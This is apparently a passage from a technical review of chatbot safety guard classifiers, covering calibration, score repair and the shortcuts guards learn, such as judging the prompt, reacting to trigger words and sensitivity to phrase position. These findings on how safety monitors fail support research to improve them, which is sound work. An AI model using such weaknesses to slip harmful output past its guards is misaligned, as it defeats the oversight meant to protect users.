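| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 16.1% | 0.166 | 0.51 |

Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated than the newer Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, with a lower ECE than either. Larger guards were not reliably better calibrated than smaller ones. Qwen3Guard's ECE fell from 16.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 13.8% at 8 billion, but ShieldGemma's was lowest at its middle size. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), a comparison of several kinds of text classifier, also found that calibration stayed flat or got worse as models grew.

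Qwen3Guard separated harmful from harmless texts better than any other guard in the comparison, despite its high ECE. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.941, compared with 0.927 for LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard's ECE may depend on whether controversial texts count as unsafe. The comparison counted them as unsafe, and the ECE was 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation data. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, counting them as safe raises the model's F1 on that dataset from 68.8 to 81.3, so its calibration there would probably improve as well.

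The 2026 figures are lower than those from 2024, but this doesn't mean that guards have improved. The newer average leaves out the two prompt sets that contain only unsafe prompts. It also adds PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Even on datasets that both papers used, the same guards got different results:

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3, 2024 | Llama Guard 3, 2026 | WildGuard, 2024 | WildGuard, 2026 |
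|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% | 23.2% | 12.7% |

Liu and colleagues used a random sample of 2,000 BeaverTails responses and cut them off at 500 tokens, which may explain part of the gap on that set. This cannot explain the gaps on the three prompt sets, which more likely come from differences in the guards' instructions or in the calculation. The newer ToxicChat figure for Llama Guard 3 is at least below the guard's error rate, as expected from an overconfident model. Guards can only be compared using figures from the same paper.

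Even without PHTest, LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE, at 7.7%, compared with 8.8% for WildGuard and 9.8% for Llama Guard 3. *Safety Reconstructed* also tests the same LLaDA weights with an ordinary verdict token, but reports only F1 and ranking quality for that version, not calibration. The better calibration could therefore come from the backbone or the training data rather than the scoring method.

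Llama Guard 4 has an unremarkable ECE but by far the highest log loss. A guard that gave every message a probability of 50% would have a log loss of 0.69, less than half of Llama Guard 4's 1.69. A guard that misclassified one message in eight, and gave the correct label a probability of one in a million each time, would have a Brier score of 0.125 and a log loss of 13.82 / 8 = 1.73, both close to the values reported for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 therefore seems to have made many of its errors with almost complete certainty. This extreme confidence barely affects the ECE, because confidences of 99.9% and 99.9999% fall in the same bin and differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

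### Whether heads are better calibrated

Yousefiramandi and Cooney argue that a classification head has a structural advantage because it outputs probabilities, while a generating model outputs text that needs further scoring. They measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 for their Llama head on storage patents and 0.017 on the WIPO patents, in one training run each. They conclude that a deployer could use the head's probabilities without recalibration, accepting labels above 0.9 automatically and sending those below 0.7 to a person, but that written verdicts would need recalibration first.

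The experiment never measured the calibration of the written verdicts, so it cannot support the comparison. A written verdict also yields probabilities, which can be read from its label tokens.

The ECE of 0.094 for storage patents is not especially good. If all the miscalibration is overconfidence, the head's average confidence was 97%, but it was right about 87% of the time. ECE also doesn't measure how often the labels with confidence above 0.9 were right, which the proposed rule depends on.

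The WIPO figure looks better because most labels are absent from most patents, as Yousefiramandi and Cooney acknowledge. If every patent had exactly one of the 14 labels, and all labels were equally common, a model could get an ECE of zero by ignoring the text and giving each label a probability of 1/14. Its Brier score would be 0.066. The actual head's Brier score was 0.019, so it had learned to tell the categories apart, but its low ECE isn't evidence of that.

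Overconfidence in both heads and written verdicts usually comes from training past the point where the test loss starts to rise. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of test messages right and the gap between its two logits is always 3, which gives a log loss of 0.20. If training continues until the gap is 6, the loss on the training set keeps falling as long as the classifier labels nearly all of those examples correctly. On the test set, accuracy stays at 95%, but the log loss rises to 0.30 because the errors are now more confident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this to explain why base language models tend to be well calibrated while trained classifiers often are not. Developers of language models stop training before the test loss rises, whereas developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often continue. Yousefiramandi and Cooney chose the version of each head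 with the best F1, which does not prevent this.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) gives a more direct comparison of two guards trained on the same 123,093 examples. ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard for text and images, uses a classification head, while GuardReasoner-VL, which has 3 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning before the verdict. ResponseGuard's ECE was 4.3%. For GuardReasoner-VL, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, which leaves little room for choosing a threshold. If more than 1% of harmless responses share the highest score, no threshold can keep false positives to 1% and still flag anything. GuardReasoner-VL accordingly lost recall when Na allowed only 1% false positives.

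The reasoning probably causes most of this. Once a model has written that a response is harmful, the word "harmful" is almost certain to follow, so the verdict token's probability reflects the written argument rather than the model's doubt about the case. In principle, a developer could recover some of that doubt by sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the verdicts. But when Na resampled the reasoning, only 2.5% of text verdicts and 7.8% of image verdicts changed, so most averages would still be close to 0 or 1.

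ResponseGuard's head, which compares the hidden state with stored reference vectors for safe and harmful content, may also help because it limits the logit to between −10 and 10. This rules out the extreme certainty that Llama Guard 4 seems to have, but Na did not test whether the limit improves calibration. The comparison therefore favours a head over a verdict that follows written reasoning, but not over a verdict given in the first token.

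*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) makes a small comparison of heads and encoders on a different task. It tests two linear probes (heads trained on a frozen network) against a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder. On four kinds of text, the probes' ECE ranged from 0 to 0.010. RoBERTa's was between 0.002 and 0.006 on three and 0.033 on the fourth, restaurant reviews. Both designs can therefore be very well calibrated on suitable data. None of these studies measures a head, a written verdict and an encoder on the same task.

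### Predicting how a response will end

One unusual test compares guards that have classification heads with guards that write their verdicts. After the first ten tokens of a response, each guard must predict whether the finished response will be unsafe. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a guard for this task in *ProbGuard*.

To create a training target, they let a chatbot continue the same partial response 16 times. A judge model called CalibEval then labeled each completed response. If it found 4 of the 16 unsafe, the target was 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict this share with the loss

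−[C ln Ĉ + (1 − C) ln(1 − Ĉ)]

where C is the target and Ĉ the prediction. The loss is lowest when Ĉ equals C, so pushing the score to 0 or 1 is costly whenever the outcome is open. Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers also sampled continuations, but they used them to mark the first harmful token and not as probabilities.

At each step, ProbGuard receives the chatbot's 50 most likely next tokens, whereas ordinary guards receive only the one the chatbot picked. ProbGuard looks up the vector for each token and averages the vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This works with chatbots that have different vocabularies, but only if the deployer has access to their output probabilities.

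Huang and colleagues tested three chatbots on three sets of prompts. These are the average ECEs over the nine combinations, measured against the same kind of target:

| Guard | How it gives its score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard, 8 billion | Trained on shares of unsafe continuations | 3.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Heads | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma | Text verdict | 13.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text verdict | 19.2% |
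| ShieldHead | Head | 27.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text verdict | 31.8% |

Neither classification heads nor written verdicts are consistently better calibrated. Qwen3Guard-Stream had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than Qwen3Guard in seven of the nine combinations, but it had been trained to handle partial responses. ShieldHead did worse than two of the three guards that write their verdicts.

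The test favours ProbGuard because the other guards were not trained to make this kind of prediction. A guard that correctly finds nothing harmful in the first ten tokens counts as wrong if the chatbot usually goes on to give dangerous instructions. Huang and colleagues state that ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine combinations. This is true of the Brier score, but ShieldHead had a lower ECE in one combination, 9.4% against 9.9%.

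Most of ProbGuard's advantage seems to come from its training target rather than from its unusual input. On one set of prompts, a version that received only the chosen tokens had an ECE of 1.8%, 4.1% and 0.6% for the three chatbots, compared with 2.5%, 2.8% and 0.7% for the full version. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit by training an ordinary guard on shares of unsafe continuations.

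The targets themselves contain errors. CalibEval recognized 94.4% of unsafe responses on one test set and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If these rates held everywhere, a partial response that never led to harm would have an average target of 0.058, and one that always led to harm would have an average target of 0.944. Sampling also adds noise. When Huang and colleagues used 128 continuations instead of 16, 3.6% of the partial responses switched between safe and unsafe.

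In a further test, six kinds of jailbreak attack produced harmful responses from an undefended chatbot in 54% of attempts on one set of prompts and 38% on another. With ProbGuard stopping responses after ten tokens, the attacks' average success rate was 0.75%, compared with 2.42% for Llama Guard 3. But ProbGuard's 3,000 training prompts were all harmful, so it may overestimate the risk in ordinary conversations.

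### Repairing the scores

Developers can adjust a guard's scores without retraining it. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. In the earlier example, logits of 4 for "yes" and 1 for "no" gave a score of 0.953. With T = 2, they become 2 and 0.5, and the score drops to 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.818. Developers choose the T with the lowest log loss on a set of labeled examples. With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the messages or any verdict, so accuracy stays the same.

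Contextual calibration corrects a guard's bias towards one label without using labeled examples. The guard first classifies an empty input, such as a single space. For each real message, the method divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The reasoning is that an unbiased guard would give both labels the same probability when there is nothing to judge. Batch calibration instead divides by each label's average probability over a batch of real messages.

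Liu and colleagues tried all three methods. They fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. The table gives the average ECE.

| Guard and task | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
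| Llama Guard 3, responses | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. The gains are small, however, and several guards got worse.

WildGuard gives an input of a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 0.995 / 0.005 = 199 for every message. A message with an unsafe score of 0.05 ends up at 0.91. This reduced WildGuard's ECE to almost zero on the two prompt sets without safe prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data, where 69% of the prompts are safe.

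The same two sets explain why the method appears to work for some other guards. Without them, contextual calibration raises the average ECE on prompts from 20.7% to 22.0% for Llama Guard 2 and from 19.2% to 19.9% for Llama Guard 3. Of the three Llama Guard models, only the original still clearly benefits, with a drop from 19.7% to 17.8%.

Batch calibration fails for a related reason. It assigns 0.5 to any message whose score equals the batch average, which makes sense only if about half the batch is unsafe. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%.

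Temperature scaling works better when the temperature is fitted on labeled examples from the same source as the test data. On WildGuard's test prompts, the original Llama Guard had an expected calibration error of 28.6%. A temperature fitted on XSTest reduced it to 26.0%, and one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data reduced it to 19.9%. The remaining error is large because a single temperature lowers the confidence of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts alike, even though this guard's "safe" verdicts are much less reliable.

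Platt scaling can correct such a one-sided error. It replaces the gap z between the two logits with az + b, where a acts as a temperature and b shifts all scores towards one label. Amadori (2026), in *Marimba*, applied it to a small classifier that predicts from speech whether a person has finished talking. Values of a and b fitted in advance raised the ECE on one test from 0.034 to 0.041 and barely lowered it on recordings of meetings, from 0.207 to 0.200. Refitting them on 200 labeled excerpts from the same set of meetings lowered the ECE there to 0.011. The classifier still did not predict the end of a turn well. Given one excerpt where the turn ended and one where it did not, it scored the first higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

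Temperature scaling alone lowered ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. In both successful cases, the developer had labels from a suitable source. With a few hundred such labels, recalibration takes little enough effort to try on any guard.

### When harm is rare

A guard that is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark can be miscalibrated on ordinary traffic, because the share of unsafe messages is different. Suppose half of a guard's training data is unsafe and its scores are well calibrated on such data. Among messages that score 0.95, 19 are unsafe for every safe one. If only 1% of real traffic is unsafe, there are 99 safe messages for every unsafe one, so the same score corresponds to 19 unsafe messages for every 99 safe ones. The probability that a message with this score is unsafe is then 19 / 118, or about 0.16.

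| Share of traffic that is unsafe | Probability of harm at a score of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 |

In terms of log-odds, the correction is a constant:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[r / (1 − r)] − ln[s / (1 − s)]

If unsafe messages make up 50% of the training data but 1% of the traffic, the correction subtracts about 4.6 from every score's log-odds. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it only multiplies the log-odds, but Platt scaling can because it also adds a constant, b.

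When 1% of messages are unsafe, a message needs a score of 0.99 to be as likely unsafe as safe, and about 0.9995 to be 95% likely to be unsafe. The deployer then depends on small differences between scores close to 1, where the guards are often least reliable and the expected calibration error (ECE) is least informative.

The correction assumes that the unsafe messages in the traffic resemble the unsafe ones in training, and likewise for the safe ones. But a chatbot gets many plainly harmless questions that would never score 0.95, so the true probability may be higher than 0.16. New kinds of harmless message that trigger the guard would lower it. Deployers can check by labeling a sample of real messages with scores near their threshold. A random sample of all messages is inefficient, because 1,000 messages would contain only about ten unsafe ones.

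Published guards and benchmarks rarely use realistic proportions of safe and unsafe text. LLaDA-Guard's training data had equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and its probability formula is also based on equal shares. Among the datasets that Liu and colleagues used, 50% of the SafeRLHF responses and 44% of WildGuard's test prompts are unsafe, compared with 13% of ToxicChat, which comes from a public chatbot demo.

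The share of unsafe training examples also affects which texts a guard flags. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, raising the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1 made the guard classify some borderline texts as safe instead of unsafe. This agrees with the formula, in which doubling that ratio halves the odds of "unsafe", so a borderline text's score drops from 0.5 to 0.33.

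The Qwen team used this effect to train the strict and lenient models behind the "controversial" label. But in their report, they describe the strict model, which tends to predict "unsafe", as trained with extra safe examples, and the lenient model as trained with extra unsafe ones. That contradicts both their earlier finding and the arithmetic, so they probably swapped the two descriptions. Developers who follow this recipe should use labeled examples to check which of their models is strict.

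## Shortcuts that classifiers learn

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. For example, some guard models flag a harmless response because the question sounded dangerous. Shortcuts are easy to miss because a classifier that uses one is still right on most of the training data and on any benchmark that resembles it.

### Telling a shortcut from other faults

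*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) distinguishes the intended features of a text, such as what its writer wants, from shortcut features, such as particular words. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data, but changing it without changing the intended features would not change the correct label. A classifier relies on the shortcut if such a change alters its output.

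Label noise consists of wrong labels that follow no pattern, so it gives the classifier no feature to learn. A biased classifier favours one label on every input, as WildGuard does with "safe". Adding a constant to the score can correct a bias but not a shortcut, because a shortcut affects only texts that have the feature it relies on. In an ordinary error, the classifier gets a hard case wrong and no irrelevant feature explains the mistake.

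Researchers cannot tell from a single wrong verdict which fault caused it. A guard model that flags "Kill the lights" may be reacting to the word "kill", or it may flag most short commands. To find out, they change one feature of the prompt at a time and compare the verdicts.

### Why a loss on the label allows shortcuts

Suppose half of the training texts are unsafe, and a shortcut predicts the right label for 98% of all the texts. A classifier that uses only the shortcut can lower its average loss from 0.69, the loss from giving each label a 50% probability, to 0.10. It can achieve this 86% reduction without learning anything about harm.

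Once a classifier relies on a shortcut, further training does little to correct it. The gradient for a logit is p − y, the predicted probability minus the label, so on texts where the shortcut works, its size has dropped from 0.5 to 0.02. The few texts where the shortcut fails still have large gradients, but a large network can memorize them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports this pattern in a classifier for toxic comments. Its gradients soon vanished on comments where the shortcut worked, while on the others they started high but eventually shrank too.

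Classification heads and text verdicts can both have this problem, because their losses are nearly the same on the verdict token once the model always answers in the right format. A verdict that includes a category code requires slightly more of the model, which must recognize violence, for example, to write the code for it. But the model can often infer the category from the prompt alone.

### Judging the prompt instead of the response

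Lenin and colleagues trained the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming guard with a classification head, on 478,532 responses. Of the 144,721 unsafe ones, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. The correct label almost never changed partway through a response, so the guard could do well without checking anything after the opening.

To test for this, they built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays harmless.

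| What the first version flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe response (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both responses | 45.8% |
| Neither response | 40.4% |
| Only the safe response | 0% |

The guard classified both responses the same way in 86.2% of pairs. On the unsafe responses, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began, so the harmful text typically can't have triggered it.

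Lenin and colleagues also argue that a guard that reads the response would sometimes flag only the safe response in a pair. This guard never does, so they conclude that it decides from the prompt. That is weak evidence, since a perfect guard would never do so either. If the response had no influence beyond random noise, the guard would flag only the safe response about as often as only the unsafe one. It flagged only the unsafe response in 46 pairs and only the safe response in none, so the response had at least some influence.

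The shortcut must involve more than the prompt, because a guard that used only the prompt would have made many errors in training. At most 55% of the training set's 264,059 responses to prompts from the harmful categories were unsafe. The opening words of the response could supply much of the information that the prompt lacks, because they often show whether the chatbot is refusing. This clue is missing from the matched pairs, where the unsafe response also opens harmlessly.

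A later, intermediate version still had the fault. Its score after the first token of a safe response was 0.59 for responses it later wrongly flagged and 0.24 for the rest. More than a third of its false alarms came within the first three tokens.

### Repairing the training data

One early attempt at a fix relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began classifying entire topics as safe.

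In another attempt, Lenin and colleagues paired safe responses with unsafe twins written by a different language model. The share of matched pairs that the guard got right rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of this discrepancy to writing style. If one model writes the safe responses and another the unsafe ones, a guard can learn a new shortcut, which is to recognize the model that wrote the response.

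The final corrective set has 106,043 responses. The same model writes both twins, which answer the same prompt and have similar vocabulary and length. An independent judge checks the labels. About half of the unsafe responses begin harmlessly. The set also covers other common errors, such as false alarms over innocent uses of "shoot" or "coke".

Fine-tuning the guard on this set alone taught it to read the response but lowered its F1. In an early round, the score fell from 72.8 to 69.1, and a guard trained from scratch on both sets reached 70.7. Lenin and colleagues explain that the corrected guard's scores were squeezed together, so that no single threshold separated safe from unsafe responses as well as before. They therefore averaged the two guards, weight by weight:

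released weights = ½ × first version + ½ × corrected version

Averaging can work here because the corrected version started as a copy of the first, so each weight still has a similar role in both.

The released guard scores 83.6, and its false alarms on the six benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains were 17.4 points on XSTest's responses and 13.0 on WildGuardTest, both of which consist mostly of safe responses. On WildGuardTest, the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, since the share of harmful responses that the guard missed rose from 28.7% to 30.1%.

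Averaging also undoes part of the correction. In an earlier round, Lenin and colleagues found that the corrected version alone had higher recall than the equal average for harm that begins partway through a response (72.6% against 47.6%), but a lower F1 (76.3 against 81.0). A deployer who mainly wants to stop harmful text early may therefore prefer to give the corrected version more weight.

The rise from 72.8 to 83.6 probably overstates the improvement on new data, because both the thresholds and the corrective set drew on the six benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues excluded copies and near-copies of the test responses, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of mistake these tests contain.

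The same recipe raised the F1 of a guard for 17 languages from 64.9 to 83.1. The guard improved mainly by missing less harm, with 76% fewer misses and 26% fewer false alarms, so its gain is not clear evidence that the recipe removes the prompt shortcut.

### The same fault in written verdicts

Liu and colleagues found a similar fault in guards that write their verdicts. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardTest and replaced every response with a single space. A blank response cannot be harmful, so the prompt should not affect the verdict on the response. The table gives the average probability of "safe" for the blank response.

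| Guard | After a safe prompt | After an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

The fault therefore occurs with both readouts. The training data is a more likely cause, since Lenin and colleagues reduced the fault in HaloGuard by changing the data while keeping the same head and backbone. However, a blank response is an unusual input, and a guard that was never trained on one may base its label on the only text available.

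*Safety Reconstructed* avoids this problem by using real responses. It uses 250 matched pairs, each with the same safe response attached to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and measures how much more often each guard flags the response after the unsafe prompt.

| Guard | Increase in flagged responses, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
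| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 |

*Safety Reconstructed* attributes the low figures for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma to their use of separate templates for prompts and responses. ShieldGemma's zero is less impressive because two of its three sizes have an F1 below 30 on both SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and so flag few responses of any kind. NemoGuard, however, reaches an F1 of 92.4 on SafeRLHF, which shows that a causal model with a text verdict can be accurate and almost free of this fault.

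The fault can also make a guard miss harm. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, found that some safety judges rely on the apparent task or the user's intent instead of the response's content. In one example, a chatbot faithfully translates a sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissing warnings about it. The request is ordinary, but the benchmark counts the response as unsafe because the chatbot adds no health warning.

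Guards can also learn shortcuts from the response. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuard's training data and found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". WildGuard relied heavily on refusal wording, while two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses relied on it much less.

### Reacting to single words

Liu and colleagues also compared how several guards responded to two prompts, the word "unsafe" alone and a single space. The last column, calculated from their probabilities, shows how many times smaller the odds of "safe" were for the word than for the space.

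| Guard | "Safe", single space | "Safe", the word "unsafe" | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% | 14 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% | 18 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% | 8 |
| Aegis, permissive version | 53.1% | 16.5% | 6 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% | 17 |

The word shifts WildGuard's odds slightly more than the original Llama Guard's, but it reverses only Llama Guard's verdict. WildGuard still outputs "safe" because it starts with such a strong bias towards that label. In a longer prompt where the two labels were nearly balanced, a shift of the same size could decide the verdict.

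"Unsafe" is a special case, since it is also the word that Llama Guard writes when it flags something, and the model may partly be copying it. Tasawong and colleagues looked for ordinary words that have become tied to a label. They scored each word w and label y in a guard's training data with

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

where LMI stands for local mutual information. The score is high if the word is common and appears mostly with that label. In WildGuard's training data, the five items most strongly tied to "safe" were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts in this data tend to be questions, whereas harmful ones tend to be commands that begin with words like "Write" or "Create".

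Tasawong and colleagues then made meaningless prompts by stringing together up to 100 words chosen at random from those most strongly tied to "harmful". The more of these words a prompt contained, the more often WildGuard and NemoGuard flagged it. Random words from the models' vocabularies did not have this effect.

WildGuard must nevertheless use more than these words, because it caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, which are mostly worded like safe ones. On average, 36% of the words in these harmful prompts are tied to "safe" and 14% to "harmful", compared with 33% and 17% in the safe prompts that WildGuard trained on. A guard that only counted such words would miss most of the harmful prompts.

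Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of single words without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted a share of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. At full strength, correcting for harmful-sounding words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, so F1 rose only slightly, from 79.6 to 80.2. Alarming words are often real evidence of harm, so a guard that ignores them misses some harmful prompts it would otherwise catch.

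Linear probes, which are similar to a classification head, have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* tests probes that detect malicious requests from a language model's hidden states. The probes ranked a malicious request above a harmless one 100% of the time, but less than 10% of the time after highly predictive words were removed. A probe with no information would score about 50%, so the edited texts must have contained misleading clues. The result shows that the probes depend heavily on vocabulary, but the size of the drop is partly due to how the words were removed.

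In practice, these shortcuts cause false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous. On PHTest, which consists of such prompts, WildGuard wrongly flagged 23%, the largest Qwen3Guard 20%, LLaDA-Guard 12% and Llama Guard 3 5%. The models other than LLaDA-Guard are all causal models that generate their verdicts as text, so the readout alone cannot explain the differences.

*Safety Reconstructed* also counts false alarms on harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, in which a text contains hidden instructions for a model. Granite Guardian's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0 to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard had no false alarms, but its lead over Qwen3Guard is small, since 3.5% is four prompts.

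### Reacting to position

A guard's verdict may also depend on where a phrase appears in a text. *Safety Reconstructed* tests this by revealing each XSTest prompt from left to right in steps of 10% and scoring it after every step. The scores of guards that predict a verdict token often jumped from low to near certainty when a single fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's scores changed more smoothly. Moving the phrase "credit card details" within one prompt reversed some verdicts.

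A sudden jump in a guard's score can be correct. The word after "Kill the" may be "lights" or "neighbours", and a good guard's score should change sharply once that word appears. The jumps show that short fragments strongly influence the score, but not that this influence is wrong.

A more direct test of position places the decisive phrase at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and adds increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several causal guards did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1. The experiment divides each guard's scores by its own best score, so the results show how much each guard deteriorates but not which is most accurate.

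*Safety Reconstructed* attributes the problem to causal attention. An early phrase's hidden states are computed without the later words. The last position can still attend to those states, but it has to pick them out from among many others.

If the mask is the only cause, sensitivity to position is a design weakness, not strictly a shortcut. Position becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data. HaloGuard's first training set shows how this can happen. Harm almost always began at the first token, so the guard had few examples of responses that turn harmful later. The causal guards in the filler experiment also differ in training data, so the experiment cannot show whether the mask or the data causes the sensitivity.

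### Asking which label explains the text

LLaDA-Guard uses a different question and a different kind of backbone, LLaDA, which is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, as an encoder does, but it can also generate text by starting with every word hidden and filling them in over several steps.

Other guards estimate which label is likely given the text. LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text is given each label, which researchers call class-conditional scoring. The score is the difference between two log-probabilities:

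s = ln p(text | context, unsafe) − ln p(text | context, safe)

The label is the only context for a prompt, while a response also has the prompt as context. A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability.

LLaDA cannot compute these log-probabilities exactly, so the guard estimates them from samples. It writes a label next to the text, hides 15% of the words and adds up the model's log-probabilities for the hidden words. It then scales this sum up to the length of the whole text. By default, it averages over three random choices of hidden words for each label.

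Suppose a response has 20 tokens and the guard hides three. With the label "unsafe", their log-probabilities are −2.0, −1.0 and −0.5, for a total of −3.5. With "safe", they are −2.3, −1.4 and −0.6, for a total of −4.3. Multiplying each total by 20 / 3 gives about −23.3 and −28.7. The score is 5.3, so the probability of "unsafe" is 99.5%, even though no token's log-probability differed by more than 0.4 between the labels.

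In principle, this method should also reduce the influence of the prompt. According to Bayes' rule,

p(label | prompt, response) ∝ p(response | prompt, label) × p(prompt | label) × p(label)

When LLaDA-Guard classifies a response, it uses only the first factor and leaves out the second, which measures how typical the prompt is of each label. The prompt still helps to interpret the response but does not count as evidence for a label by itself.

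The guard's developers trained LLaDA with LoRA on 40,000 examples, divided equally between safe and unsafe prompts and safe and unsafe responses. The loss has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy of the label − λ × ln p(text | context, correct label)

The first part pushes the scores for the two labels apart. The second, weighted by λ, rewards the model for predicting the text itself.

On six benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard has an average F1 of 84.9, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard, so its benefit is better calibration and less reliance on the prompt, single words and position, rather than higher accuracy. Each verdict takes six passes, three samples for each of two labels, while a guard that generates one token needs only one pass.

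### Objective, backbone or data

*Safety Reconstructed* attributes these improvements to the objective, arguing that a model trained to predict every word cannot rely on a few telltale ones. This argument applies only to the second part of the loss. The first part is an ordinary loss on the label, and a few words that are much more likely under one label than the other can bring it close to zero.

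To isolate the effect of the scoring method, LLaDA-Guard's developers had the same trained model predict a verdict token instead of using class-conditional scoring. Over five benchmarks, average F1 was 79.2 with the verdict token and 83.3 with class-conditional scoring. (The paper reports the second average as 85.99, which does not match its individual scores.) The gain averaged about 8 points on the two sets of responses and about 1 point on the three sets of prompts. But the model was trained only for class-conditional scoring, so the comparison favours that method. It also did not test sensitivity to position or to swapped prompts.

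In a cleaner test of the objective, Li and colleagues trained small models from scratch to recognize toxic online comments. In their class-conditional version, a causal model is given a special token for the label and then predicts the comment word by word. To classify a comment, it tries each label and picks the one that makes the comment more likely. The table gives each model's accuracy on ordinary test comments and on the group of comments it classifies least accurately, which is usually one where the shortcut misleads it.

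| Model | What it learns to predict | Ordinary accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Label from comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Causal | Comment, then label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Causal | Comment from label | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Encoder | Label from comment | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Encoder, classes balanced | Label from comment | 90.1% | 58.1% |

The three causal models have the same design and size, so the training objective alone raised accuracy on the worst group by 26 points. This gain therefore does not require a bidirectional backbone. Training a model to predict the comments without their labels did not help, which suggests that ordinary language modelling does not protect a classifier from shortcuts.

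Changing the objective lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 12 points. An encoder that Li and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments came within about 3 points of the changed objective's accuracy on the worst group and lost hardly any ordinary accuracy. The plain encoder also did much better on the worst group than the causal model with the same objective, but it was larger, with 67 million parameters against 42 million, so its advantage may not come from the backbone. On this task, though, rebalancing the data looks like a better trade-off than changing the objective.

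Li and colleagues also compared the class-conditional method with ordinary classification on artificial data in which a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the intended feature was highly reliable, the class-conditional method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples. When they made the intended feature noisier, the method did worse than ordinary classification on both common and rare cases. Harmfulness may be closer to the noisy case, since people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

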